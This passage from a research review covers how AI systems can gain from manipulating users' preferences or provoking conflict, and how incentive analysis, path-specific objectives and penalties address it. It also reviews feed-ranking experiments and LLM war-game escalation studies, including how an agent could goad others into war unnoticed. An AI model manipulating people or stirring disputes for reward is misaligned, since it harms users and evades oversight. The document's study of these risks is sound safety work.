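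As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues also tried repeatedly moving each recommender to a different copy of the simulated world, so that it would not benefit from the users it had changed. This mostly worked in the small games but failed in the news service. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) studies a related loop, in which a platform retrains its model on the outputs that users pick, while the users' preferences drift towards what the model produces.

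### Tracing the path from decision to income

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) showed how to look for an incentive before anyone has built the system, when experiments can't yet reveal it. It built on *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019), which gave the first graphical test for whether a system would gain from intervening on some part of its environment.

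A causal influence diagram maps a decision problem. It has points for the agent's decision, its utility (whatever it maximises) and each of the other factors that matter. Arrows run from causes to effects. Researchers still use these diagrams, for instance in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026).

Take the agent that carries messages on the dispute platform and earns 20 per dispute. Suppose that it also earns 5 for each message that gets a reply. Its diagram has two paths:

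message wording → reply → income

message wording → conflict → income

Suppose the agent can word a message in three ways:

| Wording | Chance of a reply | Chance of a dispute | Expected income | Expected income with disputes held at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | 40% | 5% | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| Plain | 80% | 10% | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Sharp | 70% | 30% | 9.5 | 5.5 |

Sharp wording earns the most, and all of its advantage comes from disputes, since it gets fewer replies than plain wording.

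The agent has a control incentive over conflict if its influence on conflict, taken by itself, matters to its income. To check this, start from the agent's best decision and leave everything unchanged except conflict, which takes the value it would have had under some other decision d. There is a control incentive if

E[income with conflict as under d] ≠ E[income]

In the table, sharp wording is the best decision, with an expected income of 9.5. If disputes occurred only as often as under plain wording, sharp wording would earn 5.5. The two incomes differ, so the agent has a control incentive over conflict.

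Everitt and colleagues proved that a diagram can often show, without any arithmetic, whether a control incentive over a variable is possible. It is possible exactly when a path of arrows leads from the decision to that variable and on to the utility. Such a path does not guarantee the incentive, because the wording might have no effect on how many disputes occur.

Everitt and colleagues say that a variable has positive value of control if an agent would gain from being able to set it. A war has such value for a speculator who has bet on it, but the speculator has no control incentive because no arrow in the diagram runs from the speculator's decisions to the war. The diagram is the same whether a contract pays an agent 20 per dispute or deducts 20, so the test does not show whether the agent would gain by causing disputes or preventing them.

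The platform could remove the path by replacing the payment per dispute with a flat fee. The agent would then try only to get replies, so it would choose plain wording and give up the extra income from disputes. But people in a dispute may write more messages. If so, the diagram has another path, from wording to conflict to replies to income, which the flat fee would not remove. Facebook's feed had such a path because it counted an angry comment as much as a friendly one.

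A recommender rewarded for clicks might change users' opinions to get more of them. Everitt and colleagues suggested rewarding it instead for predicted clicks, using a separate model to predict what the user would have clicked before the recommender had any influence. The recommender would still gain by choosing posts that suit the user, but not by changing the user's opinions. If the company retrained the prediction model on users whose opinions had already shifted, the reward would depend on those shifts again.

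### Putting a price on changed preferences

Removing the incentive may not be enough, because a system can change people without gaining from it. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposed estimating before release how a new recommender would change its users, and penalising those changes during training.

Their method trains a model on past records of what users saw and chose, then uses it to predict how preferences would develop under a recommender that nobody has used yet. The researchers compared the predicted preferences with users' initial preferences and with the preferences users would have developed under random recommendations. They called the changes under random recommendations "natural" shifts.

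They tested this on simulated users because nobody can directly observe a real person's preferences. In some regions of the simulation, users chose more consistently, and a recommender could get more engagement by moving them there. One recommender looked only at the next choice, and another used reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to maximise engagement over a longer period. The table gives both recommenders' scores with and without the penalty. The last two columns show how well the chosen items would have suited the users if their preferences had followed one of the reference points instead.

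| Recommender | Engagement | With initial preferences | With natural shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-horizon | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short-horizon, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-horizon, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without a penalty, the long-horizon recommender got the most engagement, but from items that its users would not have valued at the start. The short-horizon recommender also shifted preferences, though less. The penalty worked, but it reduced the long-horizon recommender's engagement by about 30%. Carroll and colleagues described this loss as slight, but a company whose revenue depends on engagement might consider it large.

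These figures assume perfect knowledge of how users change. When the researchers trained the long-horizon recommender on their learned model instead, the penalty still raised the sum of the three scores, from 3.36 to 15.52. The learned model ranked the two recommenders correctly, but it estimated the sum for the harmful one, trained without the penalty, at 7.17, more than twice the actual total.

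A platform could apply the same approach to hostility by estimating how many more quarrels a new feed would cause than a random one. The choice of reference point would matter a great deal. In the week of a bitter election, people may become more hostile whatever they see, so a feed that calmed them would also depart from the "natural" course. Carroll and colleagues accept that their penalty may discourage some harmless changes.

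*Constructive Alignment* (2026) later proposed replacing the penalty with two caps, one on how far a system may shift a person's preferences in a single step and one on the total shift over a longer period. Unlike a penalty, a cap applies however much extra engagement the shift would bring. Someone still has to measure the shift and decide how much is acceptable.

### Not rewarding effects that run through conflict

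It can be hard to decide what people's preferences ought to be, and therefore which changes to penalise. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) describes a way to avoid that decision. The designer picks a "delicate" part of the world that is hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate. Training then ignores whatever the agent gains by influencing that part, but still rewards its other effects.

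In one example, an agent is rewarded for reaching an ice cream before it melts, but a person blocks the short path. The agent can walk the long way for a reward of 1, or push the person into a river and take the short path for a reward of 10. An ordinary agent pushes the person. A path-specific objective scores each action as if the person were still on the path, so pushing brings no benefit and the agent walks the long way. If the person ends up in the river for some other reason, the agent takes the short path.

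On the dispute platform, the designer would mark conflict as delicate and make plain wording the default. Training would then score every message as if the chance of a dispute were 10%, as in the last column of the wording table. Plain wording scores 6.0 and sharp wording 5.5, so the agent chooses plain. It no longer instigates disputes, but it still tries to get replies and, like Simmel's idle third party, still collects 20 when people quarrel for their own reasons. Compared with sharp wording, it gives up an expected 3.5 per message.

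Unlike deducting money for each dispute, this objective gives the agent no reason to hide complaints. But it also gives the agent no reason to settle disputes, so a platform that wants the agent to settle them needs more than this objective.

Scoring messages as if the dispute rate stayed at 10% may not even stop the agent from sending sharp ones. Suppose sharp wording got replies 90% of the time instead of 70%. It would then score 6.5 and beat plain wording, so the agent would choose it for the replies. There would still be three times as many disputes as under plain wording. Although the conflict would be a side effect, the people in those disputes would be no better off.

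Farquhar and colleagues found a similar problem when they tried their method in the simulated news service. The method slowed the change in users' interests with little loss of accuracy and added less than 15% to training time. But interests still drifted, because the simulated users came to like whatever they were shown more often. Even random recommendations caused some drift. Removing an incentive makes people safe only if the system's other behaviour is unlikely to harm them. Farquhar and colleagues call this condition stability and admit that it is hard to prove.

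The designer also needs to know what would have happened under the default. Experiments alone cannot show this for effects that unfold over several steps, so the designer needs a simulation or further assumptions. Farquhar and colleagues suggest simulating a trusted default policy, forecasting how the delicate part usually develops, or holding it at its present value. Assuming that the number of disputes stays at today's level is easy, but inaccurate if that number would have changed anyway.

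### When fragile trust is worth more than open conflict

A control incentive shows that conflict affects an agent's return, but not how much conflict the agent would choose. Everitt and colleagues say that their diagrams cannot compare the strength of different incentives. Economic models allow this comparison because they specify how much the agent gains and loses.

Hirota (2025), in *Rational Adversaries and the Maintenance of Fragility*, modelled an outsider who gains when two people fail to cooperate. In one version, each person gets 4 if both cooperate and 2 if neither does. Someone who defects against a cooperator gets 5 and leaves the other with 0. The outcome depends on how much weight each gives to the other's payoff relative to their own. Both defect if the weight is below ¼ and cooperate if it is above ⅔. In between, which Hirota calls the fragile cooperation band, each does what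 they expect the other to do.

The outsider receives whatever the two lose when cooperation collapses, but only once. A collapse now would give it 4, because the pair's total would fall from 8 to 4. If cooperation later becomes more productive and yields 4.5 each, a collapse would give it 5. The outsider can therefore gain more by waiting, but the risk is that the two may come to trust each other so much that they are harder to divide.

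In Hirota's worked example, causing a collapse costs the outsider 0.2 inside the band and 0.4 if the weight has risen to ¾. Keeping the pair inside the band costs 0.1 per period, and the outsider values next period's income at 95% of today's. Paying 0.1 now to save 0.2 later is worthwhile if the chance that cooperation becomes more productive in the next period is above about 53%. If the chance is between 25% and 53%, the outsider does better to leave the pair alone and return later. If it is below 25%, causing a collapse immediately is best. The two may cooperate while the outsider waits. The model predicts how long they stay vulnerable, but not how often they fight.

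Hirota applies the idea to a social media platform that maximises engagement. The platform does best when users distrust each other enough to post rebuttals but are not so hostile that they leave or attract regulators, and it spends money on moderation to keep them in that range. In the return formula, its stake in conflict would be positive until users started to leave, then negative.

Much of this result comes from the assumptions. Hirota assumes, without offering data, that lasting disagreement maximises engagement. The platform also earns money every day rather than once at a collapse, so its choices only resemble the outsider's. Hirota acknowledges that high engagement would not prove that a platform values its users' losses.

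### Elites that choose how divided the public is

*Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) models political elites who can pay to change public opinion. In each period, an elite wants one of two policies and needs at least half the public to support it. Its preferred policy may change with events. Large changes in opinion cost disproportionately more than small ones. Kunievsky measures polarisation by how close opinion is to an even split.

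Suppose 70% of the public supports a policy the elite now wants, but there is an even chance that the elite will want the opposite policy next period. Getting its preferred policy is worth 900 to the elite, and moving opinion by x percentage points costs x². If the elite waits, it may have to shift opinion 20 points at a cost of 400, so its expected cost is 200. If it shifts opinion 10 points now, it pays 100 and has an even chance of paying another 100 later, for an expected cost of 150. Shifting about 7 points now is best, at an expected cost of about 133. The elite therefore weakens support for a policy it currently wants, because the majority is cheaper to reverse when the public is more evenly divided.

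Kunievsky proves that a single elite never moves opinion away from an even split. When he solved the model numerically over many periods, cheaper persuasion made elites intervene more widely and move opinion towards an even split faster. His proof of this effect assumes that the value of future periods stays the same when persuasion gets cheaper today. If persuasion gets cheaper in both periods of the example, the best first move is still about 7 points. In that case, cheaper persuasion matters mainly because elites can afford interventions that were too expensive before.

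Competition can instead leave the public less divided, because each elite wants to protect its policies from the other. Suppose a rival with opposite aims takes over next period. If the public were evenly split, the rival could get its way by changing very few minds. If the policy is worth 900 to the rival, it will shift opinion by at most 30 points to get it. So if the first elite raises support from 70% to 80%, the rival gains nothing by overturning the majority. Kunievsky calls such a position a "semi-lock".

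If persuasion cost half as much, the first elite would need about 92% support to deter its rival. If it cost a quarter as much, the rival could afford to overturn even unanimous support, and no lock would be possible. In Kunievsky's long-run calculations, opinion also converges on an equal split when persuasion is very cheap, even with two elites. Competition therefore offers protection only while persuasion remains fairly expensive.

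An even split differs from hostility, since people can divide equally over a tax and remain friends, while two groups of unequal size can hate each other. The model also leaves out any damage division might do to the elites themselves. It explains why someone might want a divided public even if they neither enjoy nor profit from the quarrels, but it contains no evidence that elites behave this way.

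### Incomplete diagrams

The path test's reliability depends on the diagram, including which parts the engineer marks as delicate. *Rational Silence and False Polarization* (Sarkar and Hadfield, 2024) models users who choose whether to speak and how harshly. In the model, harsh language from the other side makes moderates fall silent, and a recommender that maximises engagement can amplify the effect. The public debate becomes more extreme although nobody has changed their mind. If the engineer had marked only users' opinions as delicate, the test would miss this effect, because the recommender changes who speaks without changing what they believe.

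A diagram with a single decision-maker also treats the disputants as part of the environment, although they may respond to the agent's strategy. If buyers and sellers learn that the agent makes messages harsher, they may ignore its tone or stop using it. *Graphical Models for Decision-Making* (2025) explains how multi-agent influence diagrams represent these responses by giving each party its own decisions and utility. To build one, the engineer also has to know what the disputants want.

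### Incentives that agents do not act on

Even a correct diagram cannot show what an agent will do. An agent may never discover that sharp messages earn money, or may find an easier way to earn it. Carroll and colleagues built their simulation so that the long-horizon recommender would act on its incentive, and they warn that real systems may not. Ward and colleagues proved that an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if a path runs from its decision through that outcome to its utility. A correct diagram without such a path therefore rules out intention, but a path alone does not prove that the agent intends the outcome.

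*Instrumental Choices* (2026) describes a way to test whether language model agents act on such incentives. The agents do office tasks in which a shortcut may help. In one pair of versions, the agent has permission to take the shortcut in both, but the shortcut is useful in only one. If the agent takes the shortcut more often when it is useful, that is evidence that the benefit affected its behaviour. Setting the dispute agent's stake to zero is a test of the same kind.

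### Short planning horizons

Training an agent on one step at a time can remove some of these incentives. *MONA* (2025) describes a method that replaces rewards for later consequences with an overseer's approval. The paper uses Everitt and colleagues' path test to prove that such an agent has a control incentive over the current state and its rewards, but not over later states and rewards. An agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning has control incentives over all of them.

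Training the dispute agent on one message at a time removes its incentive to write a sharp message that starts a dispute weeks later. The incentive remains if the dispute starts with the next reply and the agent gets paid at once, because the whole sequence happens within a single step. An overseer who approves of profitable disputes would also bring the incentive back.

A company can undo the protection without changing the agent's training. Suppose it runs twenty versions of the agent, each trained on one message at a time, and every month replaces the least profitable with copies of the most profitable. Versions whose wording happens to cause disputes weeks later would earn more and spread, much as the cooperators did in Krueger and colleagues' game. To prevent this, the company would have to exclude dispute income from both the monthly comparison and the training.

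## 2023 to 2026: experiments on whether engagement ranking causes hostility

Posts about political opponents get more shares, but this does not show that ranking by engagement makes people more hostile. The ranking would have to show people more hostile posts than they would otherwise see, those posts would have to change how people feel about the other side, and those feelings would have to change what people do. Researchers tested some of these steps by changing real users' feeds, first in partnership with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, and later without help from platform companies.

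Most of these experiments measured affective polarization, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other one. The usual survey question is a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate each party from 0 degrees (cold) to 100 (warm).

### The Meta election experiments

In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues gave randomly chosen Facebook and Instagram users a feed with the newest posts first, while a comparison group kept the ranked feed. The experiment ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020, with more than 20,000 users on each platform.

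People with the chronological feed spent less time on the platforms. They saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources, but on Facebook they saw fewer posts with slurs or uncivil language. Neither affective polarization nor the other main political attitudes changed significantly. A companion study removed all reshared posts from the feeds of about 23,000 Facebook users for three months (summarised in Princeton SPIA, 2023). These users saw much less political news and clicked less, but their attitudes did not change either. The project's latest paper, *Untrustworthy Sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues, 2026), also reports no effect on attitudes from content by pages and accounts that repeatedly published misinformation.

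Meta made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's ranked feed around the election, partly to make false claims of voter fraud less visible, so these studies did not always test the usual feed. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, pointed out that Guess and colleagues had not reported these changes. Guess and colleagues found 40.9% less untrustworthy content in the ranked feed than in the chronological one, so the chronological feed had about 69% more. Bagchi and colleagues estimated from other Meta data that the untrustworthy share of news views fell by about 24% after the election. Without that fall, the chronological feed would have had only about 29% more than the ranked one. This figure is rough because the two teams defined untrustworthy sources differently and the experiment began weeks before the election.

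The emergency changes could also have hidden an effect on attitudes. If they made the ranked feed calmer, the two groups' feeds differed less than they would have in an ordinary month. Bagchi and colleagues cite Facebook employees who claimed that the company later withdrew the changes to increase growth.

Critics also accused the academics of letting Meta control how they coded their variables. González-Bailón and Lazer (2025), who had both worked on the project, rejected this in *Scientific standards suffer from misrepresenting past work*. *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer* counters that other researchers cannot replicate findings that depend on a company's own classifiers, and that the original papers never explicitly mentioned the emergency changes. The second objection is more serious here, because those changes altered the feed that the chronological feed was compared with.

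Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* lists the researchers' explanations for the missing effect. Three months may be too short for an effect to appear. People with a chronological feed also saw posts from friends whose feeds were ranked, so the ranking could still influence what reached them.

### What Twitter's ranking added

A feed can be hostile because the user follows hostile accounts. To separate that choice from the effect of ranking, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared two feeds for each of 806 Twitter users. In February 2023, the researchers collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking had picked for each user and the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then rated all the tweets in random order.

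The ranked tweets expressed more hostility towards political opponents, by 0.24 standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how much ratings normally vary, and researchers usually consider an effect of 0.2 small. The gap was much larger for anger in political tweets, at 0.75. After reading the ranked political tweets, users felt 0.17 standard deviations worse about the other side and slightly better about their own.

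Users rated the ranked political tweets as less worth seeing than the chronological ones, by 0.18 standard deviations, although they slightly preferred the ranked tweets overall. Twitter's own tests had shown that ranking made people spend more time on the site. People can evidently spend time on political posts they would rather not see, so ranking for engagement does not always give them what they want.

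Milli and colleagues therefore built a third feed from the tweets that each user had said they wanted. It contained less hostility than the ranked feed, mainly because it dropped attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before, and the feed did not significantly improve how users felt about their opponents. The researchers then broke ties by ranking calmer tweets above hostile ones that the user wanted equally. This greatly reduced the hostility without filling the feed with posts from the user's own side. Both versions chose from only about twenty tweets per person, so a platform choosing from thousands might get different results.

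The study is good evidence that ranking added hostility to people's feeds. Its evidence about users' feelings is weaker because they reported their reactions to one tweet at a time, right after reading it. The participants were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users as a whole.

### Moving hostile posts up or down

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, tested the effects of showing people more or fewer hostile posts for a week. Participants installed a browser extension that reordered their feeds on X (formerly Twitter), so the researchers did not need the platform's permission. A language model checked each political post for eight signs of hostility or contempt for democracy, such as partisan animosity and support for partisan violence. A post with at least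 four of these signs counted as hostile, and about one post in ten met that threshold.

The researchers ran two experiments in the summer of 2024, each with its own control group. After three days with an unchanged feed, participants spent a week with hostile posts moved down, or with extra ones moved up:

| | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| People in the experiment | 727 | 529 |
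| Change in hostile posts seen | −91% | +23% |
| Warmth towards the other party | +2.1 degrees | −2.5 degrees |
| Plausible range (95% confidence interval) | +0.2 to +4.1 | −4.8 to −0.2 |
| Anger while scrolling, out of 100 | −5.1 | +5.1 |

Participants' feelings about the other party changed about as much as they would have in three years at the rate American polarization has been rising. The changes in anger did not show up in the survey after the experiment, and nobody knows how long the changes in warmth lasted. Most participants (74%) said they had noticed no effect on their experience of X, so they were probably not just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

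Oddly, a 23% increase in hostile posts had as large an effect as a 91% cut. The plausible ranges are wide, so the true effects may differ. The added posts also matched the participant's own politics, which may have made them more persuasive than the average hostile post.

The preprint found no significant change in time spent, likes or reposts. The final version, *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, appeared in *Science* in November 2025. It reports that people with calmer feeds spent slightly less time on X and liked fewer posts, according to The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*. The preprint also found that political posts got more engagement than other posts, but that hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones. If that holds generally, ranking by engagement may spread hostility mostly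 because it promotes political posts of all kinds.

Every participant's feed in these experiments was still based on X's engagement ranking. The results show that hostile posts affect feelings, but they don't show how much hostility X's ranking causes compared with a feed that ignores engagement.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

In the summer of 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned 4,965 American users to X's ranked or chronological feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). They also recorded which feed each person had used before. About three quarters had been on the ranked feed, which was the default.

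Switching from the chronological feed to the ranked one increased people's use of X by 0.14 standard deviations on a combined measure and moved their views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations to the right. For example, they were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Their affective polarization did not change. Switching from the ranked feed to the chronological one had no significant effect on opinions or polarization.

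The ranked feed showed 27% more posts from political activists than the chronological one and 58% fewer from news organisations. The researchers found that opinions probably moved in only one direction because new users of the ranked feed began to follow conservative activists, whose posts would then also appear in a chronological feed. People who had used the ranked feed for years had presumably followed such accounts already, so switching it off changed less. People who choose the chronological feed may also differ from others in ways that the survey did not capture.

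This could explain why Guess and colleagues found no change in political opinions when they switched ranking off. It does not explain why they found no change in affective polarization, because affective polarization also stayed the same on X when people switched ranking on. The X result is hard to dismiss, since the study lasted seven times as long as Piccardi's one-week experiment with reordered feeds. However, only 1,206 people had started on the chronological feed, and some participants did not stay on the feed they were paid to use.

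### Simulated users without engagement ranking

If people sort themselves into hostile camps anyway, changing the ranking may achieve little. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Can We Fix Social Media?*, explored this with 500 simulated users. They gave the language model GPT-4o-mini a biography for each user, based on an American election survey. At each of 10,000 steps, one simulated user could write a post about a news story, repost something or follow someone.

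About 92% of the simulated users' follows stayed within their own party, judging by the average score on the study's index. A tenth of the users had roughly three quarters of all followers, and strong partisans had slightly more followers than moderates. Larooij and Törnberg concluded that these problems can arise without recommendation algorithms or any attempt to maximise engagement.

The basic version of their platform does not quite support that conclusion, because half of each timeline was strangers' posts that already had many reposts. A version that picked strangers' posts by date is a cleaner test. It spread attention much more evenly, and the most popular user had 56 followers instead of 203. But users still mostly followed their own party, and the link between partisanship and influence became stronger. Partisan separation in the simulation therefore did not depend on engagement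 ranking.

The study measured who followed whom and who became influential, but not how people felt about the other party, so the separation it found does not establish hostility. The link between partisanship and follower numbers was also weak in the basic version, with a correlation of 0.11, which means partisanship accounted for only about 1% of the variation.

Simulated users may also behave differently from real ones. A language model that has just read a biography naming someone's party may follow that party more faithfully than a person would. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026), by a team that included researchers at Meta, provides some evidence that simulations can match real behavior. It simulated 13,835 users and tested ways to get them to engage with verified news. One of these, adding news posts to the feed, had effects in the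 same direction as in a similar study of people, and of a similar size for the amount of news added. The paper did not test whether simulations also reproduce partisan dislike accurately.

The findings of the simulation and the Twitter study can both be true. Milli and colleagues compared feeds for people who had already chosen whom to follow, and found that ranking added hostility beyond what those choices had produced.

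### Bridging-based ranking

Bridging-based ranking favours posts that people on both sides of a divide approve of, even if other posts get more responses. X uses it for Community Notes, short corrections that users write and other users rate as helpful or not. In its basic form, the published formula predicts each rating as

rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

Here μ is the average rating, iᵤ is how generous the rater usually is, and iₙ is how helpful the note is to people in general. The software also places each rater (fᵤ) and each note (fₙ) on a scale that it works out from who agrees with whom. When a rater and a note are on the same side, the product fᵤ × fₙ is positive and accounts for the extra approval. X shows a note if iₙ, the approval that does not come from taking sides, is at least about 0.4.

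Suppose 80 raters are on the left (fᵤ = 1) and 20 are on the right (fᵤ = −1), and that μ + iᵤ is 0.2 for all of them. One note mocks the right, and another corrects a date:

| Note | Left approves | Right approves | All raters | fₙ | iₙ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mocks the right | 90% | 10% | 74% | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Corrects a date | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.4 |

The mocking note wins a simple vote, but only the correction reaches 0.4 under bridging. The real software adds safeguards, such as those against notes with few ratings.

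Most posts in a feed have no such ratings, so a bridging feed has to predict approval or judge each post by its text. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested both approaches in the largest independent experiment so far. They chose three designs through a competition among researchers and added two of their own. For six months around the 2024 US election, 9,386 people used a browser extension that changed what they saw on Facebook, Reddit and X, except in a control group.

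One design, Diverse Approval, replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both average Republicans and average Democrats to find valuable. Two others used software from Google's Jigsaw unit, which partly funded their inclusion. Uprank Bridging ranked posts higher if they showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning. The other Jigsaw design also subtracted points for insults, attacks on identity and moral outrage. The Challenging Stereotypes design showed posts in which liberals or conservatives took unexpected positions, and Add News inserted stories from credible outlets with varied politics.

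Across all five designs, the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other shrank by an average of 1.5 degrees, partly because they felt cooler towards their own side. The effect on the study's main polarization index was only 0.027 standard deviations. It was only just statistically significant, and the researchers had tested nine other main outcomes, so chance could explain it. But all five designs moved polarization in the same direction, and the result resembles Piccardi's, which makes chance less likely.

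Only Add News and the version that also moved toxic posts down had significant effects of their own, of about 0.04 standard deviations each. The effects of Diverse Approval and Uprank Bridging were not significant. The differences between designs are too uncertain to rank them, but so far the evidence is better for showing people less outrage or more news than for promoting posts with cross-party approval, which is the idea behind bridging.

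Engagement changed little. Daily active time fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit but rose by 0.32 minutes on X. Diverse Approval was an exception, reducing time on X and having no significant effect on Facebook or Reddit. These figures cover only desktop computers, although people mostly use social media on phones. Participants also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, mainly with Add News and Challenging Stereotypes, and this might worry a company more than the small loss of active time.

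Larooij and Törnberg had also tried bridging, using the same kind of software to find constructive posts. The share of follows within a party fell only from about 92% to 87%, but partisan users lost much of their advantage in attention. However, attention became even more concentrated on a small set of high-scoring posts.

### Exposure, feelings and behaviour

The results conflict less when sorted by what they measured:

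| Change to the feed | Exposure | Feelings towards the other party | Behaviour online |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronological instead of ranked (Guess and colleagues) | Less incivility on Facebook, more politics | No clear change | Less time spent |
| Ranked instead of chronological (Gauthier and colleagues) | More activists, less news | No clear change | More use, new accounts followed |
| Hostile posts moved down (Piccardi and colleagues) | 91% fewer hostile posts | 2.1 degrees warmer | Little or no loss |
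| Five alternative rankings (Stray and colleagues) | More constructive posts or news | Party gap 1.5 degrees smaller | Time down on two sites, up on X |

The evidence is strongest on exposure. Engagement ranking changed what people saw on every platform researchers examined, and on Twitter it clearly favoured hostile posts.

Feelings toward the other party changed when researchers targeted particular kinds of posts, but not when they replaced the whole ranking with a chronological feed. This may be partly because a chronological feed changes many things at once. On Facebook it reduced incivility but added political and untrustworthy content, and these effects could cancel out. It probably also removes far fewer hostile posts than Piccardi and colleagues did. If it removes a quarter of them and the effect is proportional, people would warm to the other party by about 0.6 degrees, which is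 too small for an experiment with a margin of error of two degrees to detect. This estimate could be too low, though, because a small increase in hostile posts had a large effect, which suggests the relationship is not proportional.

The main behaviours the experiments recorded were time spent, likes, reposts and follows. Stray and colleagues asked about support for partisan violence and found no significant effect. None of these studies shows that engagement ranking led anyone to harass or attack an opponent. They took place in the United States, so they provide little evidence for or against the claims about Myanmar and Ethiopia.

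Every experiment on real users changed what some people read, while politicians, journalists and activists kept writing for everyone else's engagement-ranked feed. Even the chronological feeds were full of posts by people who had learned what gets shared. If a platform changed its ranking for everybody, the Spanish parties that told Facebook they used "what works" might find that different posts worked, in which case the experiments would have underestimated the effect of ranking. Measuring the full effect would require changing the feed for whole communities, including the people who write the popular posts.

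Companies also appear to gain less from hostility than from engagement. Ranking by engagement made people use X more, but moving hostile posts down reduced use only a little, and four of the five alternative rankings appeared to increase time spent there. A company could probably remove much of the hostility without losing much engagement, as Facebook did when it stopped counting angry reactions.

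## 2024 to 2026: language model agents in games of war and alliance

Unlike a feed, which can only rearrange what people have already written, a language model agent writes its own messages and takes its own actions, so it has more ways to start a quarrel. From 2024 on, researchers tested how such agents handle conflict by having them play states at war, rivals in board games and programmers with conflicting instructions, and many of the agents escalated. But most of these experiments made every agent a party to the conflict, and none varied what an agent gained from a fight between others, so they provide little evidence about whether agents stir up conflict among others for their own gain.

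### Eight nations and an escalation score

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, had eight agents, all using the same language model, run imaginary countries for 14 simulated days. Each day the agents chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to a nuclear strike, and another model summarised the consequences. Some simulations began peacefully and others just after an invasion or a cyberattack. An agent's escalation score depended on the actions it chose. Each action carried points for severity, from −2 for a step such as opening peace talks to 60 for a nuclear attack, as Elbaum and Panter (2025) explain in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*.

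All five models that Rivera and colleagues tested showed some escalation, and most escalated even from a peaceful start. The simulated countries built up weapons against each other and, in rare cases, used nuclear ones. The models included GPT-4 and Claude 2, which are long out of date, so these results are weak evidence of how often current agents would escalate.

With eight countries in the game, a war between two left six bystanders. Each action changed only the figures, such as military capacity and national income, of the country that took it and its target. A bystander could therefore become relatively stronger while others fought, but the war did not improve its own figures. The researchers also classed messages as neutral, so an agent that goaded two neighbours into war by private message would have looked peaceful.

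Rivera and colleagues warned that the wording of their prompts probably affected the results. Elbaum and Panter tested this by rerunning the peaceful version with one small model, Mistral-7B, which they expected to escalate readily. They changed the model's temperature, which controls how random its output is, or added fewer than 50 words to a prompt of about 1,800.

| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
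|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1) | 6.37 | – |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Agent first writes about balancing goals and risks | 4.61 | 28% |
| Agent first writes about ways to de-escalate | 2.76 | 57% |

With the de-escalation prompt, violent actions fell by more than 80% and nuclear attacks stopped. Elbaum and Panter concluded that calls to restrict language models in national security work were premature, but ten games per setting with one model are too little evidence for that conclusion. They also did not measure whether the countries achieved their goals, so some agents may have kept the peace by giving up their goals. If a fifty-word prompt can halve escalation, a user who stands to gain from conflict could write a similar prompt to increase it.

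### When one attack ends the game

In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) modeled war as a game in which two agents each choose, every round, to attack or do nothing. The first attack ends the game. From best to worst, the outcomes for an agent are attacking while the other does nothing, both doing nothing, both attacking, and doing nothing while the other attacks. Chupilkin gave the agents this ranking in words, without numbers.

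Four models each played 20 games in each of four versions, for a total of 320. The percentages that ended in war were:

| Version | GPT-5 | Gemini | GPT-5 Mini | Sonnet | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents, unknown number of rounds | 95 | 90 | 75 | 0 | 65 |
| Three agents | 100 | 100 | 95 | 30 | 81.3 |
| Two agents, told there are 10 rounds | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Two agents who can send messages | 90 | 50 | 30 | 0 | 42.5 |

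When the agents knew which round would be the last, war broke out every time, even with Anthropic's Sonnet, which otherwise never attacked in two-player games. In the last round there is no future cooperation to protect, so both agents should attack. If both expect that, they have nothing to protect in the round before, the ninth, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first. Many agents wrote out this reasoning, and 60 of the 80 games ended in the first round.

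No agent in this game can gain from a fight between others, because an agent that does nothing while another attacks gets its worst outcome. The higher rate of war with three agents therefore doesn't show that third parties stir up conflict for their own benefit. Part of the increase arises because three agents give three chances for somebody to attack, instead of two. If each agent attacked independently, as often as its model did with two players, a third agent would raise the rate of war from 65% to about 71%. Most of the remaining increase came from Sonnet, which went from no wars to six in 20 games.

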